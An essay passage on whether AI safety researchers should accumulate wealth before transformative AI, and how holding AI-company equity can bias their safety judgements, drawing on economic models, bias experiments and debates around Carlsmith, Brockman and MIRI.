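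Alexander replied in the comments that an AI is more likely to follow its developer's written instructions than to act on its own idea of the good. Companies already tell their models to respect the law. Secretly making a model obey only the chief executive would require the alignment staff's cooperation and risk prison. Alexander also argued that policymakers would be too busy to redesign property during such a crisis, so money might survive by default. Other commenters answered that a company could serve its own interests just as well as one person could, and that new elites have often displaced old ones when technology changed.

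Alexander's account seems more plausible if the change takes years and several companies stay in the race. It is much weaker if one company suddenly gets far ahead, because then nobody is strong enough to enforce anyone else's rights. The researcher's $10 million would be worth whatever the new rulers allowed, and she would be better off having a say over the AI's instructions, or knowing someone who did. At Anthropic, a share with no economic value already carries most of the general shareholder vote. Someone who thinks one company is likely to get far ahead has a reason to seek a position of influence but very little reason to seek money.

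Even a lawful transition could cancel some claims. TechRepublic reports that, as of September 2025, Microsoft's licenses to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI's board declared that AGI had arrived. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, could have lost access to the technology just as it became most valuable.

#### Redistribution

Alexander considers it "pretty likely" that governments will intervene. Voters tolerate large fortunes partly because the economy needs investors, and they may feel differently about immortal billionaires who no longer do anything useful. A tax could shrink the owners' share of the world's wealth without confiscating their fortunes. If the economy grows by 30% a year and owners earn 25% after tax, that share falls by about 4% a year and halves in 18 years.

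Companies could also share the gains without a tax. OpenAI once capped its investors' profits at 100 times what they put in and promised the rest to its nonprofit. Alexander thought this was about as responsible as an AI company could be. If profits were enormous, the nonprofit's present 26% stake would give it far less than the cap would have. OpenAI still argues for large reforms, and said in an April 2026 policy paper that minor changes would not be enough if superintelligence disrupted work and public finances together (described in Harvey 2026, *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*).

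In this future, the researcher lives comfortably either way, and her savings let her buy a little more of whatever is still scarce. The more confident she is that wealth will be redistributed, the less she needs to protect herself now.

#### Property rights preserved

Savings buy the most if the law and existing ownership survive, but even then their value depends on what the saver owns. Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house is almost useless for making computers or robots, whereas the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which could one day hold solar panels. Shares in companies should do better than houses. But Alexander warns that early leaders, such as IBM and Yahoo, don't always profit from a revolution, so he prefers funds that hold the whole stock market. An engineer with all her savings in her employer's stock is therefore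 poorly prepared even for the future in which savings matter most.

Ten million dollars is also a tiny share of the world's wealth, about one fifty-millionth if the total is $500 trillion. A patient altruist could increase that share. If capital earns 30% a year and other owners spend a sixth of their income, their wealth grows by 25% a year. If she spends nothing, hers grows by 30%, and her share doubles in about 18 years. This is the best argument for saving until after the transition, but it works only if property rights last for decades, taxes stay low and she remains altruistic.

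### A race to save

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which everybody expects wealth to decide who controls AI. In the model, households know that transformative AI might arrive in any year. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. Households stop earning wages, and the AI's earnings go to whoever controls it.

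The total amount of labor stays the same, but the model divides it among households according to their wealth at that moment. If household *i* has wealth *w*ᵢ, its share is:

share of household *i* = *w*ᵢ^λ ÷ (the sum of *w*^λ over all households)

The number λ (lambda) measures how strongly a household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household with twice the wealth gets twice as much, and if λ is 2, it gets four times as much. Maresca doesn't specify whether the rich get more through markets or through politics. He thinks λ may be well above 1, because the wealthiest are best placed to win control of AI.

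This gives households an extra motive to save, because a dollar of capital earns its usual return and also increases its owner's share of everything AI workers will ever earn. People who expected to be much richer soon would otherwise save less and spend more now, but this motive leads them to save about 80% of the economy's output, a figure that Maresca himself calls extreme.

#### Why nobody gets ahead

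Suppose two households have $100,000 each and λ is 1. Each is deciding whether to save another $20,000 or spend it. Leaving AI aside, each would rather spend it, and saving it would feel like losing $5,000. AI labor will be worth $200,000 in total.

If neither household saves more, each gets half of the AI labor. If only one does, it has $120,000 of the combined $220,000 and gets 54.5% of the AI labor. The extra 4.5 percentage points are worth about $9,100, so it gains about $4,100 after the $5,000 cost, while the other household loses about $9,100. If both save more, each has $120,000 of the combined $240,000, so each still gets half and has paid $5,000 without gaining any AI labor.

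| | Other household spends | Other household saves |
|---|---|---|
| **You spend** | No change | You lose $9,100 |
| **You save** | You gain $4,100 | You lose $5,000 |

Each of the two households does better by saving, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had agreed to spend. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Maresca's model has the same dilemma with many households instead of two.

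Maresca's result depends on all households having the same wealth and beliefs. In reality, an AI researcher who expects the transition can increase her share of wealth by saving while most people, who don't expect it, spend. The model also assumes a fixed supply of AI labor, but companies can build more chips, so one person's AI workers need not come at another's expense. Both simplifications make saving look more futile than it would be for her.

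The dilemma applies better to rivals within the industry. If cautious and reckless researchers get rich equally fast, the cautious ones gain influence in absolute terms but not relative to the reckless ones. This happened to some extent in the 2026 elections, when each AI network spent much of its money countering the other.

#### The interest rates it produces

Households in the model can buy capital or lend their money. Only capital counts when the AI labor is divided, so households that lend get less of it and demand high interest to compensate. Maresca calculated first-year interest rates using two sets of forecasts for when transformative AI will arrive, one from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and the other from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus forecasts put more of the probability on the next few years.

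| How much wealth matters | One year, Cotra | 30 years, Cotra | One year, Metaculus | 30 years, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| More (λ = 2) | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| Much more (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase in the one-year rate comes from moving from λ = 0, where wealth doesn't matter, to λ = 1. Under the Metaculus forecast, that change adds more than 13 percentage points, while going from 2 to 4 adds less than one.

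### Do real interest rates support this?

Real interest rates are far below these levels. In 2025 the US government could borrow for 30 years at a little under 5%, or roughly 2.5% above inflation. Maresca's model has no inflation, so the 2.5% is the fair comparison. With λ at 1, his 30-year rates are nearly five times that. The observed rate is even below the 5.66% to 7.21% he gets when wealth doesn't matter, and is close to the 2.8% his formula gives for an economy where nobody expects transformative AI. One-year rates would be a poor guide, because the expectation of faster growth alone raises them only from 2.8% to about 3%.

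Lenders seem to expect neither explosive growth nor intense competition for AI labor. People who lend for 30 years lose a lot of money if they are wrong about growth, so their expectations are some evidence against short timelines, though weak.

The forecasts in the model come from people who follow AI closely, and Maresca says the average household probably believes something quite different. Rates may be low simply because most lenders haven't thought about transformative AI. The few who have can't easily correct the market, because government bonds are worth tens of trillions of dollars, while all the equity awards of Anthropic's employees came to $232.5 billion at the offer price. Central banks, government borrowing and pension funds that need safe assets also affect rates. No real population would save 80% of its output, so rates would rise by less than the model predicts even if everyone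 believed the Metaculus forecasts.

High rates would be hard to interpret too. In an earlier model by the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, which Maresca built on, long-term rates rise whether people expect a catastrophe or a boom, because people who think they will soon be dead or rich have little reason to save. A rate of 12% could therefore mean that lenders expected money to be very powerful after the transition, or that they expected nobody to survive it.

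Low interest rates create an opportunity for researchers who think lenders are wrong. Someone certain that money will be worthless in 2035 could take out a 30-year loan at an ordinary rate, spend it on AI safety now, and expect the later payments not to matter. Very few people seem to do this. Some may be unable to get such a loan, or may reasonably fear bankruptcy if AI arrives later than they expect, but a person who won't borrow even a little on these terms probably isn't certain that money will become worthless by then.

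### When should a donor spend the money?

One participant in the exchange between Rudolf and Kokotajlo compared giving $1 million now with saving it for later. $1 million is two billionths of the world's $500 trillion in wealth. Most people will spend their money on themselves, so an altruist's influence over the things she cares about might be ten times her share of wealth, or two parts in 100 million. Suppose instead that spending another $10 billion on AI safety now would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Then $1 million would lower it by one part in a million, which is 50 times as large.

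The one-point figure is a guess, and the comparison treats a small share of the future as equal in value to an equally small chance of having a future. But the guess could be almost 50 times too high without changing the answer, because saving is better only if the $10 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.02 points. Confiscation, war and the end of money matter less to the comparison. A 60% chance that one of them would wipe out her savings would reduce the value of saving by a factor of only two and a half. Kokotajlo's best argument is that so few people are spending money on AI's development today.

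He and Rudolf were debating whether to spend before or after the transition. A donor who has decided to spend before it still has to choose a year. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares how much good a given effort would do if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison leaves aside how likely each date is.

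Forethought argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves would be a good one. The benefit is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. This challenges the assumption, held by many people concerned about AI, that they should concentrate on the earliest possible date for transformative AI, when the danger is greatest and the fewest people are working on it. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated the value of a future without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is a nearly ideal future. One gave 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043.

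The two disagree widely about how good the future will be, but both rank a 2035 transition highest. An early transition makes it easier for a tiny group to seize power, and a late one gives China's government more influence. The future is worth 29% or 54% more with a 2035 transition than with a 2027 one, depending on whose estimates are used. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

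Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well do best to focus on earlier dates for transformative AI. It advises donors to focus on dates closer to 2035. Nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027, because building organizations and training researchers takes time. Later, donors may be able to hire AIs by the thousand to do research, as Rudolf predicted, while humans still control them. For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favors even longer timelines.

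The researchers write that their estimates could easily have produced a different ranking on another day. The practical point about spending is more reliable because it depends only on how fast people can put money to use. It also suggests that a researcher's work and her money are most useful at different times. If she can do good safety work, she should probably start now, while much of her money could wait a few years.

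That creates a problem for people whose money is in AI stock. Forethought notes that investments in today's leading companies pay off best if AI arrives soon, since the market could crash or other companies could overtake them if it takes longer. So the shares will probably be worth most when there is least time to spend the money. Many Anthropic employees can't give away most of their stock before spring 2027. If AI research were fully automated by the end of that year, they would have about eight months to give it away, while thousands of colleagues looked for the same good projects. If it happened in 2035, they would have plenty of time, but keeping everything in one company until then would be a big risk.

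Nobody knows when the transition to transformative AI will come, so a donor can decide each year whether to give now or wait another year. If there is a 10% chance that the transition will come within a year and make her money useless, waiting is worthwhile only if the money would do at least 11% more good next year if the transition hasn't happened by then. If the chance is 30%, the money would have to do 43% more good. Investment returns, better projects and newly trained researchers might plausibly provide an 11% improvement, but 43% is a lot to expect. A donor who thinks the transition is probably close should therefore give quickly, even to projects that aren't quite ready, while one who expects it in the late 2030s can be choosier. A donor who puts shares into a donor-advised fund is still waiting, because the money has no effect on AI until she recommends a grant.

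## Does holding AI wealth change a person's judgement?

A donor who is waiting for the right year to give often still has her money in her employer's shares. Meanwhile, she may have to judge whether the company's next model is safe, and the answer affects her wealth.

Wealth could distort a researcher's decision in two ways. It might bias her beliefs, so that she sincerely concludes the profitable course is safe. Or she might recognise the danger and go ahead anyway, because her interests differ from everyone else's.

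A shareholder can have all the facts right and still want to release a dangerous model, because she bears only a tiny part of the risk. This is true even though her shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone. Suppose that releasing a model would add $5 million to the value of her shares and one percentage point to the chance of human extinction. Many people would accept a 1% chance of dying for $5 million. But the release would also impose that chance on eight billion other people, most of whom would get nothing in return, and the expected number of deaths among them would be 80 million.

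Giving up the shares helps both with a biased belief and with someone who already understands the danger, while better habits of reasoning can help only with the biased belief.

### The argument over Joe Carlsmith's equity

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had studied AI risk for nearly seven years, to join Anthropic and help design the character of its Claude models. He wrote that companies like Anthropic were building technology with a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. Readers of his announcement wanted to know why he was comfortable taking equity in the company.

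Adam Scholl, who had earlier asked Holden Karnofsky about his wife's Anthropic shares, thought refusing equity was one of the most basic precautions for such a job. Carlsmith might conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe, and Scholl didn't want him to lose a huge sum if he did. Scholl added that people who assess risk at AI companies would ideally sell their other AI stocks too, but he considered shares in their own company the worse problem because they can affect its value.

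An Anthropic employee replied that owning equity barely affected their decisions. They had found it easy to pledge half of it to charity, and they didn't notice their shares influencing them when they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. They reasoned that if they cared much about the money, they would work harder to reduce their taxes. They thought that a person's friends and colleagues distort judgement far more than equity does, and that the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco matters at least ten times as much.

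Another reader answered that nobody is aware of everything that influences their decisions, so never thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect on the employee. The employee agreed that outsiders had little reason to take their word for it, but remained confident.

The point about taxes is better evidence than the rest, because it concerns what the employee does rather than what they notice about themselves. Their other main argument was that their own shares hardly changed their incentives, because colleagues with similar values held far more stock and planned to donate it. If that is right, every altruistic person at Anthropic, with or without shares, has a reason to hope that its products are safe to sell. Refusing equity would then achieve less than Scholl hoped, but the conflict of interest would be larger than the one created by any single employee's shares.

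Carlsmith accepted that the equity created a real conflict of interest. He thought it could bias safety evaluations, and that what is best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He wanted money to donate, help his family and perhaps raise children, as well as security and the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He also pointed out that employees without equity may still keep quiet to protect their salaries. He decided to accept the equity for now and keep thinking about whether to give it up.

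This is more candid than claiming that all the money is for charity, but postponing the decision means Carlsmith would make it as a shareholder, possibly with much more at stake, among colleagues who had mostly kept their shares. One participant worried more about him than about the other employee, because the public might one day need to trust Carlsmith's word on something important.

### Jay Bailey's experiment on himself

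Jay Bailey, who works on AI safety, found evidence of the effect in himself while applying for jobs. One was on a safety team at Google DeepMind, and his main alternative was Australia's new AI safety institute. He suspected that most people who join AI companies think the incentives won't affect them, and that most of them are wrong. As a precaution, he promised himself and several people close to him that if he joined such a company, he would donate all the extra pay he got from choosing it over a lower-paying job.

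Almost immediately, he became much less interested in the DeepMind job. He didn't have an offer yet, so he wasn't giving up any definite sum. He already lived well below his means and didn't think he had good reasons to want more money. He noticed that the salary was attracting him only when he compared the job with and without the extra money.

Bailey's case is enough to refute the claim that anyone who feels indifferent to money must be unaffected by it, but a single case can't show how common or how large the effect is. Bailey also suspected beforehand that money would influence him, and people who look for a change in their feelings are more likely to find one. He reported a change in his interest in the job. He didn't report that he had come to think the work less useful or the company more dangerous, so his experience is evidence more about motives than beliefs. He suggested that motives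 might still affect beliefs, because it is so hard to calculate which job does the most good that people can drift towards the best-paid one they can plausibly justify.

Another explanation, suggested by a commenter, is that Bailey may have disliked the thought of making the donations more than he missed the pay, since giving away a large sum can feel like a loss even to someone who would never have had the money without the job. He could check this by imagining that DeepMind had offered the lower salary from the start. The commenter was probably right if the job then seemed fine, but if it seemed just as unattractive, the money had been attracting him.

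Another reply pointed out that donating the surplus might do a lot of good, which ought to count in favor of the DeepMind job. Bailey had already acknowledged this potential benefit, but admitted that the "abstract good" did not move him emotionally the way a large salary did.

### Experiments on self-serving judgement

A controlled experiment can avoid the main weakness of Bailey's case by randomly assigning people different incentives. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a road accident. One student in each pair played a plaintiff suing for $100,000, and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, both guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and they earned money or credit towards their grade for a good guess.

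In 26 of the pairs, which received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants'. The judge had awarded $30,560. Since everyone had the same facts and a reason to be accurate, the gap reflects biased belief rather than a bargaining tactic. The gap is more striking because the students had held their roles for no more than about an hour.

The other 23 pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Their gap was only $4,676, and 4% of them failed to settle within half an hour, compared with 35% of the pairs who made no list. With so few pairs, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The instructions also warned students that judges' rulings are often worse than people expect, so some may have moved their guesses in the direction suggested. But a warning alone probably doesn't explain the result, because telling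 people about the bias made no difference in Babcock and Loewenstein's earlier research. Those participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated an experiment that had found that people settle less often when they know which side they are on. Their results largely matched the original.

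People's judgement also depends on when they learn what they stand to gain. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client, for a commission that depended on which one they recommended. Advisers who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards. People apparently find it harder to talk themselves out of an honest opinion they have already formed.

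Many people would rather not have this protection. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) reports experiments with more than 9,000 participants. In these, 30% preferred an arrangement that made it harder to distort their own beliefs, while over 40% preferred one that made it easier, even if they had to pay for it. Wanting the protection did not make people less selfish unless they also received it. Under the same title, Lai, Wang and Yang (2026) have registered a replication that runs until February 2027.

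Experiments have also found people giving self-serving advice, whether or not they had first convinced themselves it was good. *The Psychological Consequences of Advice Giving* cites one experiment in which about 80% of advisers gave their clients inferior advice and another in which at least a third followed their own interests.

These experiments apply only partly to AI companies. The participants advised strangers for small sums, while an AI researcher has strong opinions, a reputation to protect and perhaps millions of dollars at stake. Larger sums could make her more biased or more careful. The evidence about AI's dangers is also much vaguer than the evidence about a car accident, so it leaves more room for self-deception.

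The finding about timing helps explain why safety researchers feel confident in their own judgement. Someone who became worried about AI in 2018 and joined Anthropic in 2023 formed her basic opinion before she had any shares, like the advisers who looked at the investments before learning their commission. But she already has shares when she evaluates each new model, which puts her in the position of the advisers who learned their commission first.

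### What sponsorship does to drug research

Drug research offers a large body of real-world evidence on whether money affects expert judgement. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, drew on 75 papers to compare studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with studies that had other funding (*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, 2017). Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. So if 50 out of 100 studies with other funding found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would do so.

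The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks of research quality, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their results, so a reviewer who checked only their methods would miss much of the problem.

Companies may also choose to sponsor trials of products they already expect to succeed, which would improve their results without biasing any scientist. The comparison can't fully separate this from bias, because nobody assigned sponsors to drugs at random. The same difficulty affects *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which reports that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and about 80% of those with mixed funding.

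Animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, are a partial exception. In *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, the independent studies found larger benefits. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies had conclusions that favored the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. With so few studies, that difference could be due to chance, but it fits Cochrane's finding that sponsorship affects how scientists describe their results as well as the results themselves.

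The closest equivalent in AI is a company's safety report on its own model. Cochrane's figure of 1.27 doesn't apply to these reports, because AI has no agreed test of danger comparable to a drug trial, but they are probably biased in the company's favor too. A researcher with $10 million in company stock also has far more at stake personally than most scientists with a drug company grant. Readers should therefore pay more attention to a report's test results than to the company's summary of them.

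### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

Carlsmith disclosed his equity to his readers, just as scientists now routinely disclose their funding. Disclosure takes little effort, but it can make advice worse.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. In this line of research, advisers helped other people guess amounts such as the value of a jar of coins, and earned more when those people guessed too high. Advisers exaggerated even more when their conflict was disclosed. Some may have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, which psychologists call moral licensing. Others may have done so because they expected listeners to discount their advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found support for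 both explanations.

Disclosure can also make people feel more obliged to follow advice even though they trust it less, because they now know that the adviser will benefit if they do. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found this in six experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, the advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, and their listeners later found out if the advice had fallen outside it. An adviser who knows less can always say, usually truthfully, that she meant well. Cain has a stake in this argument because he is defending his own experiments, although the article declares no conflicts of interest.

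His reply still seems right for AI, because nobody can check a risk estimate the way they can check a guess about the coins in a jar. If a researcher puts a model's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1% when it is really 5%, there will most likely be no catastrophe and nobody will learn that she was wrong. Outsiders can't easily judge her reasoning either. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* quotes Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, as saying of doctors that only highly specialized experts can easily recognize a biased opinion.

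One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's post thought equity might make a safety researcher more persuasive inside the company, because she could tell her colleagues that a delay would cost her money too. This wouldn't work as well with the public, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in a company's interest, and many already think companies talk about extinction to promote their products.

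Disclosure is still useful, since a company can't keep conflicted people out of a decision unless it knows who they are. But once the company knows, it should go on to remove the conflict.

### Greg Brockman's journal

Private notes are better evidence of motives than interviews or forum posts, because the writer usually isn't trying to persuade anyone. Elon Musk's lawyers obtained the journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for a lawsuit that Musk eventually lost because he sued too late. *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted a September 2017 entry in her order sending the case to trial. In it, Brockman, who was negotiating with Musk over control of OpenAI, described the moment as the founders' only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

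Brockman also worried that a deal on Musk's terms would wreck both the founders' freedom to choose and "the economics" (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer then asked him why he hadn't donated most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

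So Brockman was thinking about his own fortune while he helped decide what kind of company OpenAI would become. The entry doesn't show that the money determined his choice, since the cost of chips was also a good public reason to want a for-profit company. When the profitable choice is also publicly defensible, even an honest diary may not reveal which reason was decisive.

OpenAI responded to Musk's use of Brockman's journal by publishing longer extracts from November 2017. In these, Brockman worried about misleading Musk. He didn't want to say he was committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a company three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. Musk's lawyers quoted both remarks as evidence that Brockman had hidden his plans, while OpenAI argues that he was explaining to himself why he shouldn't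 accept Musk's terms. Each side picked the passages that helped it, and OpenAI's response did not address the line about $1 billion.

The journal is better evidence of a personal interest than of a biased belief, since Brockman doesn't change his mind about AI's dangers in any of these entries. His financial interest is now enormous, and the $25 million that he and his wife gave to Leading the Future may serve that interest. If the light regulation that the network wants raised OpenAI's value by only 0.1 percent, his stake would gain about $30 million. He may sincerely believe that such regulation is best for the world, but neither he nor anyone else can easily tell whether he would believe it if he didn't own the shares.

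### Do critics of AI have a conflict of interest too?

People who warn about AI also have salaries, donors and friends to lose. This came up in an online dispute about Mechanize, a startup whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. Its founders wrote an essay criticizing the case for AI doom made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One reader found the essay's arguments reasonable but struggled to take them in good faith because the founders' business would profit from faster AI.

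Another reader objected that the same charge applies to MIRI, which pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. If they announced that the risk of extinction was very low, MIRI's donors might leave. The reader also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares would find it harder to use their skills elsewhere than Mechanize's founders would, who could easily switch to safety work.

Defenders of MIRI replied that these salaries aren't high for the AI industry. One said that an OpenAI researcher who studies severe risks starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in equity. Soares had been an engineer at Google and Microsoft, and could probably earn more by going back to industry. If Mechanize succeeded, one of its founders might become a billionaire.

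Yudkowsky added that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He said he had already changed MIRI's direction sharply twice. In 2001, he told a funder that making advanced AI safe might be a problem, after having promised to build it as fast as possible. In the early 2020s, he announced that technical research wouldn't make AI safe in time, and MIRI largely turned to warning the public.

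One of Mechanize's founders conceded that he stood to gain far more from his opinions than Yudkowsky did from his. But he had publicly argued against AI doom since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. He said that if he only wanted money, he could have kept quiet and spent the time on his business. He thought people generally overestimate the influence of money and underestimate the influence of their social group. A reader answered that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, and that people will give up a lot to keep believing a flattering story about themselves.

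The founder's point about dates is a good one, because money can't have caused an opinion that came first. It also applies to the safety researchers who worried about AI before they had any equity. But money can still stop someone from abandoning an opinion when the evidence changes, which is harder to rule out. Yudkowsky's two reversals are some evidence that he can change his mind, though he became more alarmed both times, and his donors might react differently if he became less alarmed.

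So the charge applies to both sides, but not equally. If a founder has a 5% chance of making $1 billion, his expected gain is $50 million, or more than 80 years of Yudkowsky's salary. Social pressure may be equally strong on both sides. The biases don't cancel out, because two biased people can disagree and both be wrong, so someone still has to examine the arguments. The commenters spent so much time on each other's motives that one participant counted only one comment on the essay's substance.

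### Which remedies could work?

Paying safety staff in cash instead of equity would directly address the conflict that worried Scholl, because an evaluator who owns no shares loses nothing when the share price falls. She could still lose her job for annoying her employer, but a salary of a few hundred thousand dollars is a smaller temptation than $10 million in stock.

Carlsmith pointed out that if safety staff simply gave up their equity, they would earn much less than colleagues who make AI more capable, so researchers who care about both safety and money might choose capabilities work. A company could avoid this by giving safety staff enough cash in place of equity to match their colleagues' total pay. Since Anthropic's listing, its employees can also turn some of their equity into cash themselves by selling vested shares as soon as the rules allow.

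Refusing equity outright greatly reduces what an altruist can give to charity. According to an Anthropic employee in the discussion, the company adds three dollars for every dollar of equity that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their equity. An early employee who turned down $10 million would give up the chance to send $20 million to charity, $15 million of it from the company. Later employees get one dollar for each dollar, on up to a quarter of their equity, so charities would lose $5 million if one of them turned down the same amount. Scholl's advice is easier to follow for someone who joins now, and it makes most sense for the few people whose judgement on safety the public will have to rely on.

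Bailey's remedy was to donate the surplus. This removes the temptation to spend the money on oneself, and he made his promise easier to enforce by letting people ask whether he was keeping it. Donating works best when the donor sells the shares and gives the money away quickly. A donor who pledges to give shares in five years still hopes for a high share price until then, on behalf of the charities she supports. Altruistic motives could even make the bias harder to resist, because wanting more money for good causes doesn't feel like greed.

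Carlsmith also planned to keep his living costs and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall. Anyone can do this without their employer's permission, and it makes quitting much less frightening, which helps employees who would otherwise stay because they need the salary. But it doesn't stop a person from wanting more, as Bailey found out, so it does little for employees who would stay to get rich.

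If the Anthropic employee and Mechanize's founder are right that friends affect judgement more than money does, people at AI companies should have close friends who don't work at one. Neither offered measurements, and both had a reason to prefer an explanation that didn't involve their shares. But such friendships have little downside, and they also make resigning easier, since someone whose friends all work at the company would lose much of her social life by leaving. The friends shouldn't all be AI safety advocates either, because advocates also share an outlook. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's post sensibly concluded that social bias is no excuse for keeping the equity, and that employees should address both the social and the financial bias.

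The last remedy is to set limits in advance. In a separate discussion of working at AI companies, a commenter suggested that employees publicly commit to "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider leaving, and "red lines", at which they would leave. The experiment with investment advisers supports this, since people judged more honestly when they formed an opinion before learning what they could gain. In Carnegie Mellon University's account of that research, Saccardo suggests telling financial advisers about their commissions later. An AI company can't hide the share price from its staff, but before accepting an offer, a researcher can write down what would make her resign.

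It is difficult to write limits that cover the cases that matter. In an interview, Karnofsky explained why he wouldn't tie a pause to a particular level of AI capability. He would stop if a company had an AI that could do unlimited harm and saw concrete signs that it wanted to. If the company wasn't sure, he would ask what stopping could accomplish, including whether rivals or governments would respond, which he considered a political judgement. He is probably right that no test score can settle that question, but shareholders are most likely to deceive themselves about questions like this, where large sums are at stake and the answer is unclear.

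She can reduce the danger by asking someone without shares to decide whether the company has crossed her line. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found that third parties could anticipate when people would behave selfishly, so a friend may well see the problem before she does. She can also use the exercise that worked on the business students by listing the weaknesses in her own case before each major release, starting with the reasons the model might not be safe to sell.

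## Can the argument be tested, or is it unfalsifiable self-interest?

A friend without shares can warn a researcher that she has gone too far only if the researcher has said what would count as too far. Critics of the resource argument think it sets no such limit and that no outcome could count against it. If AI turns out well, an engineer who spent ten years acquiring $10 million and a senior job can credit the influence of people like her, and if it turns out badly, she can say that they needed more influence.

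Under probability theory, a researcher can't consistently count both good and bad outcomes as evidence that money like hers makes AI go better. If she expected to become more confident either way, she should already be more confident. Suppose she is 60% confident now and thinks a good outcome and a bad one are equally likely. Her current confidence must equal the average of her confidence after each outcome, weighted by how likely each is. If a good outcome would raise it to 70%, a bad one must lower it to 50%.

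She could consistently say that neither outcome would change her mind. That is reasonable because thousands of people and several governments affect AI, so the final outcome is very weak evidence about what one person's $10 million did. But then she can't take a good outcome as proof that she was right, and her critics can't take a bad one as proof that her money was useless.

"We needed more" is sometimes true. If a three-meter flood overtops a two-meter sea wall, the town did need a higher wall. But the engineers could have said beforehand how high a flood the wall could hold back. People who seek influence over AI rarely say how much would be enough, so they can always explain a failure by saying they had too little.

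Defenders can reply that they are making a decision under uncertainty, not proposing a scientific theory. A family that buys fire insurance and never has a fire hasn't made a mistake. That is fair, but insurers have records of thousands of houses, and nobody has comparable records of people who got rich in order to steer AI. The researcher therefore has to produce some evidence of her own.

### Why a bad motive doesn't settle the matter

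Critics often add the separate charge that the researcher is greedy, but her conclusion can be true even if she is. A man selling his house wants the buyer to believe that the roof is sound. It may well be, and the buyer can have it inspected. Similarly, a greedy engineer may be right that a good alignment group is short of money, and anyone can check by asking the group what it would do with another million dollars.

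An adviser's motive matters when people have to take her word for something. An undecided listener might hear from an adviser with nothing to gain, who recommends seeking wealth 80% of the time when it would do good and 20% of the time when it wouldn't. Her recommendation should raise his confidence that it would do good from 50% to 80%. If the adviser instead wants to be rich, and recommends it 95% of the time when it would do good and 85% of the time when it wouldn't, her recommendation should raise his confidence only to about 53%.

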